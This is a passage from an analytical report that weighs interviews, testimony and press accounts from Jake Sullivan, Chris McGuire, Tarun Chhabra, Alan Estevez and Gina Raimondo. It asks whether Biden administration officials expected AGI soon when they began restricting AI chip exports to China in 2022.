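The paraphrase about the next few years may be fair, since it resembles what he had said in his own words beside Waltz four days earlier. But the column does not show whether he gave a period of years or connected it to China. The line about a technology smarter than humans is weaker evidence of his views, because it comes in a passage that begins "To distill Sullivan" and attributes the belief to "many" unnamed people. The word "catastrophic" appears in quotation marks in the headline and the first sentence, so he presumably used it, but the column never quotes the sentence it came from.

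Sullivan said failure could lead to the spread of "extremely powerful and lethal weapons", mass disruption of jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation". He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer", and that the country could seize AI's opportunities if it managed the risks. He thought the government would need "a new model of relationship" with the companies, perhaps regulation and some support, perhaps "something more ambitious than that", and said that some of the smartest people he knew were working on the answer. Governments don't usually rethink their relations with private firms over modest improvements in software, so whatever he called it, he seems to have expected AI to become powerful enough that ordinary regulation might not be adequate.

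According to the Axios column, whatever unnamed members of Biden's "high command" said in public, they were blunt in private that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI, and "that's why" they had restricted chips and chipmaking tools. If this is right, the military explanation Sullivan gave Bremmer was incomplete, and holding back Chinese AI was a goal in itself. That would agree with Buchanan's account of a group that cared about compute because it cared about AI.

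The passage is limited evidence because the columnists compressed several private conversations into a sentence that ends "they basically said", without saying who spoke or when. They also treated the first controls and those of Biden's final days as one policy with one motive. And wanting to beat China in AI does not imply any particular AGI timeline.

### Advice to a successor

Sullivan was trying to persuade the people about to take over his job to keep the controls and take AI seriously, and an official in that position tends to describe the future as urgent. This is a reason to discount his language somewhat, but his concern with AI predated these statements and went beyond defending one rule. On 24 October 2024 he had presented the administration's National Security Memorandum on AI in a speech published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). By early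 2026 he was teaching a Harvard course on geopolitics in the age of AI, according to Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026).

Sullivan's farewell statements are good evidence that in January 2025 he expected AI to change the world within a few years. He did not claim in any of them that he had foreseen the speed of AI when the administration drew up the first controls, more than two years earlier and before the release of ChatGPT. Axios's paraphrase of his warning that progress in AI "routinely exceeds projections" hints that he had not. If his own projections were among those exceeded, he expected less in 2022 than he did in 2025, and his urgency as he left office is a poor guide to what he believed when the controls began.

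## Jake Sullivan's interviews after leaving office

In interviews after leaving the White House, Sullivan talked about AGI by name, which he had not done in his farewell statements. He said it might arrive within a couple of years, but that nobody could be sure. He also recalled being convinced in 2022, before ChatGPT, that AI and computing power would matter enormously, but he did not mention AGI or a date when describing that belief.

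### How soon he expected AGI

In August 2025 Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked Sullivan how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how soon he expected powerful AI and how powerful he thought it would be. According to the transcript, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan answered that transformative AI in the next couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that governments had to plan for it. He did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said some very smart people expected it soon, while others just as smart thought several things had to happen first and might take a long time.

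Sullivan's "distinct possibility" is a weaker forecast than the "quite likely" Buchanan had given five months earlier. It could mean one chance in ten or better than even. Sullivan was also imprecise about what he was forecasting, since he treated AGI, powerful AI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as names for much the same thing.

He told Labenz that he had taken the possibility very seriously as national security adviser, but he didn't say when in his four years in the job he began to do so. He said that demonstrations of the technology "going back years now to early in my time" in the job had made an impression on him, because seeing a language model work is different from hearing it described. If "early" means 2021 or the first half of 2022, he had seen what language models could do before BIS published the first rules. He did not say what he concluded from the demonstrations about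 the future.

Sullivan's reaction to *AI 2027* suggests he was still making up his mind in 2025. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI companies setting off an explosive improvement in AI within a few years. Sullivan said he had shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask, "how right is this?" Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, while others said it was less so. He also admitted he found it hard to grasp recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build better AI, and preferred to think about concrete risks such as cyberattacks and lost jobs.

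Sullivan was no more definite in February 2026, when Walter Isaacson interviewed him for CNN's *Amanpour* (2026). He and Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, had written an article in *Foreign Affairs* that set out eight scenarios for competition with China. In the first, superintelligence is close, the country that gets there second will struggle to catch up, and China is racing to get there first. Each of these three conditions could be true or false, which would explain the eight scenarios.

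Isaacson introduced the first scenario as "maybe the most likely". Sullivan said that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, would say "this is the world we're living in", without saying that he agreed. He called it "totally credible" that rivals could instead copy each advance quickly. When Isaacson asked about robots, Sullivan said that experts disagreed over whether language models could lead to breakthroughs in the physical world. He said he was in no position to judge between them and that the United States should bet on both sides.

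More than three years after the first controls, Sullivan still treated whether AGI would arrive soon as an open question. He is unlikely to have been surer in 2022, when the models were much weaker and he had less evidence. He may have become more cautious as a Harvard professor, but he has never said that he once expected AGI by a certain date and then changed his mind.

### Two accounts of how the controls began

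Labenz told Sullivan that the argument for the controls kept changing. He said their defenders first wanted to deny China cutting-edge military applications, then to stop it from building the best AI models, and by 2025 hoped only that the United States could run many more AI systems than China could.

Sullivan replied that his own reasoning was "common sense". He said advanced chips had important national security uses, both specialised, such as weapons, and general, such as building "super powerful AI" that would give a country a large military and intelligence advantage. China was a serious competitor, so the United States shouldn't supply it with the chips. He called this "the original impetus behind the export controls". He said generative AI and large language models had since made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", referring to his slogan "small yard,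 high fence", which meant strict controls on a small set of technologies.

The plainest reading of Sullivan's remarks is that the controls began with a general worry about arming a rival, and that language models later changed officials' view of what they had to protect. If so, AI had more influence on the rules of 2023 and after than on those of October 2022. But Sullivan was speaking loosely, and he may have meant the "original impetus" to include America's lead at the frontier of AI, which he had been talking about just before he used the phrase.

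Seven months later, Sullivan told The Wire China that AI had been part of the reasoning from the beginning. The interviewer, Bob Davis, asked how a "small yard" fitted with Sullivan's statement in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Sullivan answered that "even in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, we had conviction" that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to an advantage in AI. He said a big lead in compute would help the United States keep its lead in AI, especially for national security, so selling China chips just one generation behind the best would not be restrictive enough.

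This is Sullivan's most direct statement in these interviews about what he believed when the controls began. It supports Buchanan, who also remembered a "conviction" about computing power, though the two are not independent witnesses. Sullivan also told Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, a November 2025 ChinaTalk interview, that he was lucky to have staff who would bang on his door during a crisis and remind him about matters such as chip controls. He may have got the conviction from them.

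Both accounts can be true, since Sullivan could have been convinced in 2022 that AI would transform everything and still have learned from ChatGPT which kind of AI mattered most and how much hardware it needed. But the later account makes officials look more farsighted, and Davis had just asked him to defend a statement from 2022, so I'd rely more on what the accounts share. In both, Sullivan wanted to keep China from using American chips to gain a national security advantage, and he thought AI was at least part of that advantage. Neither account includes a date. "Transform basically everything" is broad enough to cover AGI, but people have said much the same about the internet.

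Sullivan cited AGI to Labenz as a reason for keeping the controls in 2025. He said he would like the United States to win the race to develop it, and that denying China the best chips helped. The United States had never given China the jet engine or hypersonic missiles, he said, and the chips were no different. He didn't say that he had made this argument in 2022.

Labenz also gave Sullivan a chance to justify the controls by arguing that AGI was coming soon. Labenz thought the controls would limit Chinese AI for long enough to matter if AGI came by about 2030, but he was less sure if it came later, because China might have built its own chip industry by then. Sullivan answered with his common-sense argument and didn't address the timing. Someone whose case for the controls depended on AGI coming soon would probably have addressed it, though people often leave part of a long podcast question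 unanswered.

### Whether his case needs a short timeline

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told the New York Times. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the remark and argues that the objections of critics like him "hinge on the imminence of superintelligence". If that is correct, Sullivan's objection depends on superintelligence arriving soon, whether or not he says it will.

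Sullivan's stated objections to selling China the H200 don't seem to depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In January 2026 he told Tina Nguyen, in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, that chips were China's main constraint in AI and that the sale would remove it. He said Chinese companies could also use the chips in data centres abroad and become the rest of the world's AI suppliers. He expected Nvidia to suffer eventually too, as Tesla had after helping to build up the Chinese electric car industry. All of this could happen with AI only modestly better than the models of 2025, though an early date for superintelligence would make the sale look more reckless.

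By this time Sullivan was describing the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead in AI. He told The Wire China that their "intended purpose" was to give the United States a huge advantage in the most important input to frontier AI. In December 2024 he had said the purpose was to keep American technology from the Chinese military. The dispute over the H200 was about AI, so he had good reason to change his emphasis, and the change doesn't show that he had hidden his real motive earlier.

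### What kept the controls from going further

Schneider asked Sullivan how the administration had decided how strict to be. Schneider said it could have tried to cut China off from everything, but instead it issued controls that people found loopholes in the next day.

Sullivan first discussed retaliation. He said that telling China the United States was cutting it off altogether would have caused "a really dramatic reaction". Schneider asked what he would have done if China had responded to the October 2022 rules by withholding rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, whose supply China dominates. Sullivan said that officials had thought about this before they acted. He told The Wire China that a small yard was partly a signal that the United States could do more and was choosing not to, so that China would be careful about retaliating. China did restrict gallium and germanium,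 which he called "quite manageable". He contrasted this with 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent and China retaliated so strongly that Trump backed down. Sullivan admitted that the Biden administration had been too slow to reduce US dependence on Chinese rare earths.

Officials also wanted a threshold to separate chips that raised national security concerns from ordinary commercial and consumer products. China could keep buying chips for games and electronics, but officials made no exception for civilian buyers of chips above the threshold. Sullivan told Labenz that a rule allowing a chip for one purpose and banning it for another would be impossible to enforce because of "civil military fusion", the Chinese doctrine of close ties between technology companies and the armed forces. He denied wanting to deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors. A technology expert he respected told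 him that the yard should be big as well, and that the United States should control older chips too. Sullivan disagreed. He thought events in 2025 had strengthened his case for care and precision, but said it was hard to be sure.

Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia had objected to the controls in 2022 because it would lose a lot of money, and that departments within the government had "very different views". Washington negotiated limits on chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead of imposing them through the foreign direct product rule, the more aggressive option that Buchanan had mentioned. Sullivan told Schneider that this choice had caused no great fights, because most people involved felt they should negotiate with allies before coercing them. He acknowledged that China got more equipment as a result, and said he sometimes wondered whether it had been the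 right choice. He said he couldn't prove that the damage to alliances from coercion would have been worse.

That choice is some evidence about when he expected AGI. A factory that bought its machines in 2023 could be making chips a few years later, so an official who expected AGI before 2030 would have had a strong reason to stop the sales at once and repair relations with the Dutch and Japanese afterwards. Sullivan gave more weight to keeping the alliances healthy for what he called "the long game". If he did believe in 2022 that AGI was close, that belief wasn't strong enough to outweigh his concern for the alliances.

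This inference has limits. Schneider had asked what constrained the controls, so Sullivan listed the drawbacks of being stricter and didn't need to repeat the reasons for having controls. An official who expected AGI soon might also have wanted to keep allies close because of it. Some of the leniency was accidental. Sullivan said that the 2022 test based on the speed of links between chips "didn't make sense", and that officials had been "learning as we went". The gap that Nvidia used is therefore better evidence of their inexperience with the hardware than of how worried they were about AI.

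### His complaint about AI strategy

Towards the end of the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider asked which questions about AI and national policy needed better thinking. Sullivan worried that "we" were designing strategy without examining its assumptions. He described one possible world in which AGI and superintelligence are approaching fast, and another in which AI improves along a "jagged pathway", very good at some things and poor at others. He said a government should make different choices in each, but strategists don't "sit and work out what our relative confidence is" in one compared with the other. He wanted them to identify the "no-regrets moves", which make sense in both worlds, and separate them from the choices they would need to adjust as they learned more.

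He told CNN, for example, that if superintelligence is near and a late starter can't catch up, a country should invest heavily in computing power, talent and electricity, and also talk to its rival about safety. If companies can quickly copy one another's models, he said, spending huge sums to train the first one is a worse investment.

Sullivan said strategists weren't asking which world they were in. He didn't give Schneider an example of a government that had answered that question and chosen its chip policy to match. His own White House would have been an obvious example if it had settled on a short timeline.

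Sullivan may not have been talking about his own White House, though. He stopped to define "we" as "this government plus these big private companies", and he was speaking in the present tense in November 2025, when Trump was president. If he meant Trump's government, his complaint was about the strategy of 2025 and implies nothing about 2022.

I think it probably reaches further back than that. Sullivan compared the two administrations freely elsewhere in the interview, and he could easily have said here that his had done better. Instead, he said he was still thinking the problem through and working out how to express it, which suggests he hadn't solved it in office.

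His next answer gives some support to the other side. Schneider asked how he had gathered information in government, and Sullivan said that AI companies had sent senior people to explain where their technology was going. He believed in getting people with opposing views to debate a question until they had isolated their points of disagreement. After that, he said, "you just have to decide where you land". This sounds much like the exercise he wanted strategists to carry out. But he described it as a general method, and he didn't say whether his staff had ever held such a debate about AGI or, if they had, what he had concluded.

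The complaint is therefore moderate evidence that the Biden White House had no agreed timeline for AGI, but it reveals little about what individual staff members believed. Buchanan and his colleagues could have expected AGI soon while Sullivan supported the controls because they looked sensible however AI developed. Buchanan's phrase "robustly good" means nearly the same as Sullivan's "no-regrets moves", although Sullivan did not apply his phrase to the chip controls.

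### The reported exercise of 2022

The Verge's article, however, opens by reporting that in 2022 Sullivan assembled officials from across the government for a planning exercise run from the White House Situation Room. They were to consider how an AI arms race with China might turn out, including trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI", and how the government would respond. If the exercise took place before October 2022, senior officials may have been discussing AGI while others were drafting the chip rules.

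The description is Nguyen's. The year and the mention of AGI appear in her introduction but not in her question to Sullivan, which was about a "war room simulation" of the AI race that he had mentioned to TIME magazine in 2025. Her use of "possibly" in the introduction leaves it unclear whether AGI was one of the scenarios. She adds that the details and results are classified.

Nguyen asked Sullivan whether any of his team's scenarios had private companies' interests winning out over the government's. Sullivan confirmed that the team had run scenarios, but said they had not considered that the United States might roll back its own export controls and had been "presuming continuity of the export control policy". He called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

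Officials can presume that a policy will continue only if it already exists or they have already decided on it. His answer therefore fits best with an exercise held after the October 2022 rules came out. Such an exercise couldn't have been a reason for those rules, though it could have influenced the later ones. An earlier date is still possible, because Biden had reportedly approved the controls early in 2022 and the first Trump administration had already worked to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Verge doesn't give a month, so it is unknown whether the exercise or the rules came first.

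Even if officials held an exercise before the rules that included an AGI scenario, it would show only that they thought AGI was possible enough to prepare for. Sullivan's White House often prepared for events it didn't expect. He told Schneider that in the autumn of 2022, officials met in the Situation Room to rehearse their response if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The intelligence agencies had put the chance at 50 percent, but only if Russian lines collapsed catastrophically, which never happened. He told The Wire China that he had also prepared for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, though he believed Beijing was more likely to try something short of one, such as a blockade.

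## Chris McGuire: a bet on scaling laws

Chris McGuire is the only one of the three who has described how confident the officials were. He remembers that they expected AI to improve quickly as companies used more compute. They differed over how likely that was but agreed on the chip controls anyway. He gave no date for AGI.

McGuire now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He gave this account in late March 2026 on the CFR podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, hosted by his colleague Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby had supported the controls in 2022 but had since begun to doubt them.

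### The theory

Mallaby first asked how McGuire and his colleagues had ranked the risks of AI after ChatGPT came out. McGuire began his answer with 2021 and 2022, when, he said, they had a theory that "the scaling laws were going to hold". If the theory was right, AI would improve exponentially, so a technology that seemed only passable might soon be extremely good. Computing power, gathered in large data centres, would also become far more important.

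McGuire said it would be extraordinarily valuable to have a model that could think as well as humans "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task". A model that could do so at every task would be AGI, so he presented AGI as one possible result of scaling. But his argument started with niche tasks, each of which would help an army on its own: planning military logistics, making better battlefield decisions than commanders, piloting autonomous weapons, or gaining an advantage in cyberattacks.

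He came closest to giving a timeline when he said it "might not be that long" before AI was extremely good. Believing in exponential growth doesn't make this more precise. Suppose the compute used for the best model doubles every year. AGI is then five years away if it needs 32 times as much compute as today's best model, ten if it needs a thousand times as much, and twenty if it needs a million times as much. So two officials who agreed about scaling could still have disagreed by 15 years about when AGI would arrive.

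In CFR's *Are We Ready?*, an interview from about November 2025, McGuire explained why the group chose chips. He listed five things that go into AI: hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications. He thought China had four times as many skilled people as the United States, at least as much data and equally good algorithms, and adopted new technology faster. He saw a big American advantage only in hardware. His premise was that AI "has the potential to be a transformative technology", which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will be one soon.

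### Agreement without certainty

Mallaby credited the administration with "quite some foresight" for backing a trend that few people outside the AI companies believed in. McGuire agreed, but said that only some of his colleagues were completely sure that the scaling laws would hold. Others, probably including himself, thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee".

This may be the most credible part of the interview. Hindsight tends to make people sound surer, but McGuire played down his certainty just after Mallaby praised him for it. He was less well placed to know how sure his colleagues were, and he didn't name any of them.

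According to McGuire, the officials all thought the return on the controls was "very positive, no matter what". Buchanan has said that the case for the controls didn't depend on assumptions about AGI. McGuire's claim goes further, because it implies that the case didn't depend on the scaling laws holding either. It is also better evidence of the officials' motives, since he was describing how they reasoned and not just defending the result.

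Whether they were right depends on what the controls cost. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that the controls bring a benefit of 100 if scaling holds and 10 if it fails. If $p$ is the probability that scaling holds and $c$ is the cost, then:

$$\text{expected net benefit} = 100p + 10(1-p) - c = 10 + 90p - c$$

| Probability that scaling holds | Net benefit if the cost is 5 | Net benefit if the cost is 20 |
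|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −10 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 | −5.5 |
| One in nine | 15 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 35 |
| 100 percent | 95 | 80 |

If the cost is 5, the controls are worthwhile even for someone certain that scaling will fail, so officials don't need to agree about scaling or about when AGI will arrive. If the cost is 20, the controls are worthwhile only when the probability that scaling holds is above one in nine. Officials then need some confidence in scaling, but "a strong possibility" is enough. They still don't need a view on when AGI will arrive, because the benefit of 100 could consist entirely of better logistics and cyberweapons.

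"No matter what" implies that the cost of the controls was low, as in the example with a cost of 5. But McGuire defended the claim only for a world where AI chips matter a lot, in which he told Mallaby the controls were obviously good. He didn't say what the controls would achieve if the chips don't matter a lot.

He suggested an answer in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from about October 2025. He said that the United States had long kept supercomputers from its adversaries, including the Soviet Union, and that the only difference now was that anyone could buy one "in a box off the shelf" from Nvidia. The military would still benefit from this policy if AI stopped improving. He also admitted that "there are costs to this", since the controls would drive the American and Chinese technology industries further apart. An official in another department who put the harm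 at 20 and gave scaling a 5 percent chance would have been right, on those beliefs, to oppose the plan.

The example also treats the failure of scaling as a single outcome, when it could mean two things. AI might stall, in which case the United States would have lost some chip sales to prevent very little. Or AI might keep improving through better algorithms that need few chips. The controls would then have restricted the wrong thing while AI still transformed war, and a benefit of 10 seems too high for that case. In *Are We Ready?* McGuire conceded that someone might find such algorithms, but he saw good reasons to doubt it.

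Mallaby raised a different problem. He argued that by making China the enemy, Washington had given up the chance to work with Beijing to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. That loss would be greatest if scaling held and AI became very dangerous.

McGuire said the officials had considered this option and rejected it. They thought that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large American lead, and that the United States could gain and keep one. They also didn't expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith, because it saw arms control as a tool Washington had used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. McGuire had worked on nuclear arms control with Russia before turning to AI. The controls sacrificed little by ruling out cooperation if he was right about Beijing, but if he was wrong, they may have been a mistake in the scenario where AI mattered most.

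An official who expected early AGI would put a higher value on the lead. Suppose an official thinks scaling has an even chance of holding, and that a lead would be worth 500 if AGI came soon and 100 otherwise. If the drawbacks of the controls amount to 20 on the same scale, the controls are worthwhile even with no chance of early AGI. If the drawbacks amount to 75, the controls are worthwhile only if the official thinks the chance of early AGI, should scaling hold, is above one in eight. A short timeline is therefore most likely to have mattered in arguments over measures with larger drawbacks, such as forcing allies to stop selling equipment.

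### Controls that bite harder each year

When Mallaby asked about the impressive model that DeepSeek had released in early 2025 despite the controls, McGuire said it hadn't surprised him. He said the thesis had always been "boiling the frog". Each generation of leading AI models takes more chips to train than the last, so a country with a limited supply can keep up at first but later falls behind.

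Imagine, again with invented numbers, that China starts with enough chips to train ten leading models a year. The compute needed for each model grows fourfold every year, while China's supply doubles. After one year China can train five leading models a year, after two years two or three, and after three years one. After four years it can't finish even one within a year. For the first three years an observer would see China training leading models and might conclude that the controls had failed.

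McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and would be 17 times worse in two years. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) had also forecast that the gap would grow quickly, reaching 25 times by the end of 2027.

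He told Mallaby it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute to train a leading model in a reasonable time, if the United States didn't sell it many more chips. He gave no other future dates in the interview, including for the arrival of AGI.

The frog thesis is convenient for defenders of the controls because early disappointments can't refute it. McGuire used it to explain away one such disappointment, which is a reason to be wary of his claim that it had "always" been the thesis. But it does follow from the theory he described. Anyone who believed in 2021 that the best models would need exponentially more compute should have expected a chip shortage to hurt more over time.

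There is some evidence that the gap in AI itself has begun to widen. In March 2026, Mallaby put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. In CFR's *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, recorded that May, a speaker cited an American government analysis that put them eight months behind, slightly more than before. McGuire had pointed the speaker to it. Congressional testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who said in January that the gap "might even be widening".

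None of this is strong evidence, and a difference of a few months could come from how people measure the gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow China because AI has outgrown a hardware-centred approach.

McGuire admitted there were ways around the controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies can legally train models on American cloud services. They can also use distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a better one. He said that Chinese companies gain more from distillation as American models improve, so it offsets some of their growing shortage of chips.

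### How long a contest the policy assumed

Controls that hurt China more each year suit a long contest. They would have made sense to an official who expected AGI around 2030, if China's chip shortage became severe in 2027 or 2028, but not to one who expected AGI by 2025, when by McGuire's account China could still train good models.

The advantage would end once China could make enough advanced chips without foreign equipment. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have reason to aim for a fully self-reliant supply chain. In his testimony, McGuire cited an estimate by the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, that China would need 10 to 15 years to match those machines. The estimate dates from the end of 2024, so on this view the controls would have most of their effect between the late 2020s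 and the late 2030s.

That timing would have appealed to an official who expected AGI in those years, but also to one who expected only steady improvement, because a shortage of compute holds China back for as long as it lasts. The estimates also date from 2024 to 2026, and McGuire didn't say how long the group in 2022 had expected the process to take.

Mallaby said many people in Silicon Valley had supported the controls because they expected a much shorter contest, decided by an intelligence explosion in which AI improves itself so fast that the first company to get there can't be caught. The head of a major AI company had told him two or three years earlier that it didn't matter if the controls leaked, because slowing China for three or four years would be enough.

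McGuire replied that the officials had never tied their thinking to an intelligence explosion. He said they expected very powerful AI to become more and more important, "AGI or not", and wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from Sullivan's September 2022 speech. McGuire called this an enduring policy. He accepted that some people did think about the controls in terms of an intelligence explosion, but didn't say whether any of them had worked in the administration.

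This is a more direct denial than anything Buchanan or Sullivan has offered. It was easy to make, since Mallaby had just called the intelligence explosion "way too simple", and it leaves open what officials privately expected. But the frog thesis supports McGuire. If the aim had been to delay China for three or four years after 2022, the controls would have been weakest in the years that mattered.

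In his testimony to Congress, McGuire gave a reason for the 2022 controls that didn't involve predictions about AI. He told the subcommittee that Biden's officials had seen the effect of the first Trump administration's restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua had nearly gone out of business, and China still couldn't make the most advanced chips without ASML's best machines. The officials concluded that expanding the restrictions was critical to "long-term U.S. technological advantage". McGuire cited Sullivan's speech, which singled out AI, but he didn't mention scaling laws or AGI.

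The hearing was about equipment, and a Republican majority ran the committee, so McGuire had good reason to stress what the Biden administration had learned from the Trump administration. The testimony is compatible with the podcast, because the scaling laws gave the group a reason to restrict China's compute and the earlier restrictions were evidence that it could be done.

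## Accounts from Tarun Chhabra and from the Commerce and Defense departments

The two senior Commerce Department officials attribute the chip controls to the danger that China's military would use American technology, and neither cites AGI as a reason. The account of Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the NSC, is closer to Buchanan's and McGuire's. He recalls that the future of language models was a large part of the thinking in 2022, and that officials talked about nuclear weapons because people found that easier to follow.

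### Chhabra on what officials thought and what they told people

Chhabra was already at Anthropic when he spoke to Jordan Schneider on 4 September 2025 for ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Schneider began by asking for the strongest argument that chips help arm China. Chhabra said that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from view. He said companies that already sold cloud computing and cybersecurity to the state would naturally sell it AI as well.

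Schneider later asked how much a small probability of "weird sci-fi stuff" had influenced past policy. Chhabra replied with present-day examples. He said that Anthropic's engineers used its coding model for about 90 percent of their tasks, and that an attacker could probably repeat the breach of the credit bureau Equifax for less than fifty cents' worth of AI use. Chhabra used the figure about engineers to talk about hacking, although people who expect AI to start improving itself often cite such figures.

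In his next answer, he said that "a big focus" when the controls took effect in 2022 had been the development of language models and "views on where that was going". However, he said the easiest thing for people to understand was that the same chips went into computers that model nuclear weapons. He called this true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls".

No other official has distinguished so plainly between what the group was thinking about and what it told people. Buchanan gave ChinaTalk the same nuclear justification and stood by all of it, without saying whether it had been the main reason. Chhabra implies that it wasn't, and his point about scale is a good one. Schneider guessed that nuclear modelling and similar work took 0.5 to 2 percent of the chips. Smugglers could plausibly supply a weapons laboratory with that many, but they would struggle to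 supply a company training one leading language model after another. The controls were therefore better suited to slowing AI than warhead design.

"Views on where that was going" could still mean anything from better translation software to AGI. Chhabra was probably asking his colleagues to foresee much better models, not AGI. He complained that it was hard to get people to think "a year or two ahead when you're on this exponential curve", which from October 2022 meant 2023 or 2024. Buchanan has said that the disruption he foresaw was never going to arrive while they were in office.

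Chhabra's own timeline is short, but it dates from 2025 and he presented it as Anthropic's. He told Schneider that "our perspective" was that progress hadn't slowed significantly and that "transformative capabilities" would appear over the next three years, which means by about September 2028. He thought everyone should discount this forecast somewhat, but that even a 60 or 70 percent chance had significant implications for strategy. He didn't define "transformative", and Schneider was the one who used the term AGI. When Schneider described futures in which AGI solves every problem, Chhabra said he didn't expect nanobots to save the world next year, and that it was hard to know what AI would make possible even a couple of years ahead.

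Chhabra did explain how such a forecast should affect policy. He said that controls on a technology with civilian uses would always do some collateral damage, and that governments should "take more risk" if the technology could be transformative. This is a general version of the claim that a belief *added weight*. He didn't say how far officials had applied this rule in 2022.

Chhabra also gave a reason for strict controls unrelated to AI. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. Chhabra said CoCom never aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. That practice became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States no longer had a great rival planning to fight it. If China was now such a rival, he argued, Washington had to reconsider the practice. On this view, Sullivan's call for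 "as large of a lead as possible" was a return to Cold War policy, and an official could have supported it without any opinion about language models.

### Estevez: chips as better radar

Alan Estevez, a longtime defence official before he ran BIS, explains the controls in military terms. The Wire China published its interview with him, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, on 21 June 2026, making it the latest dated account in this section. Asked why the controls had been necessary, Estevez said that AI would drive the future of military operations through autonomy, faster command and control, and faster logistics. He said the United States never puts its forces into a fair fight, and he compared access to the best chips to having better radar.

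The interviewer didn't ask about AGI, but he did ask an open question about the reasons for the policy, and Estevez never mentioned AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself. He told The Wire China that officials had gone through a checklist before each major control:

- What are we trying to achieve?
- Is the control likely to achieve it?
- Can we enforce it?
- What will it do to industry?
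- Do we need allies?
- How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

Estevez said the answer to the opening question, for the chip controls, was "to slow down AI development for military applications in China". He called export controls "a time-based tool", but the date he cared about was when China could make comparable chips, because a control has no purpose after that. He said officials had recognised that the gap in AI wouldn't be huge and had wanted to keep it as big as they could.

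Estevez's military rationale was about AI in war, not the nuclear uses that Chhabra thought were easy to explain, so it includes the beliefs that AI matters to national power and that compute matters to AI. He accepted that smugglers got some chips into China, but doubted that they could bring in "the volume of chips that you really need". His focus on volume, like Chhabra's point about scale, fits AI better than weapons modelling.

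Estevez would not have let Nvidia sell China the H200, because it was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". His objection relies only on the chip being useful to the Chinese military and better than anything China can make. It doesn't depend on superintelligence being imminent, despite what Brookings claims about critics of the sale.

He also opposes the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, as Buchanan had wanted to do in 2022. Estevez would rather keep negotiating with allies. He remembered asking himself how hard he could push "without breaking something else, somewhere else". His caution, like Sullivan's, fits poorly with a belief that the next few years would decide the contest.

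### Raimondo and the "speed bumps"

Gina Raimondo's public view of the controls seemed to change while she was Secretary of Commerce. In December 2023 she said, "We cannot let China get these chips" (Martin, 2023). Three months later she promised to "do whatever it takes" to curb China's access to them (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024). But in December 2024, weeks before leaving office, she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

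In the interview reported in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’* (Ward and Fitch, 2024), Raimondo thought that keeping sensitive technology from Beijing was still important, but that export controls were little more than "speed bumps". She said the CHIPS Act, with its $53 billion for American chipmaking and research, "matters more". According to *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025), she also said that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead and "out-innovate them".

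A delay is very valuable to someone who thinks the race is nearly over. The AI executive who spoke to Mallaby said that three or four years would be enough. Raimondo treated the same kind of delay as a minor benefit, which suggests that in December 2024 she was thinking of a long race.

Two things weaken this inference. She was comparing the controls with the CHIPS Act, and she calls herself its architect, so she had reason to rate subsidies highly. She may also have been thinking more about China's progress in making chips than about its progress in AI. Estevez told The Wire China that her remark meant only that the controls would wear off over time, and said he agreed.

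After leaving office, Raimondo discussed the controls again in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*. She said it would be foolish to let China have cutting-edge technology that it could use "in a military capacity to hurt us". But she also wanted the world to run on American chips and models, which means selling them widely. She called this conflict the hardest part of her job and concluded that controls should be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and equipment.

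In the same interview she warned that AI, advancing at its current rate, would bring unemployment of 10 to 15 percent if the country did nothing to help workers adjust. She evidently expects AI to have effects well beyond the military. But when she turned to the controls a moment later, she explained them in military terms and didn't give those wider effects as a reason.

### Kahl: AGI as a subject, and controls that buy time

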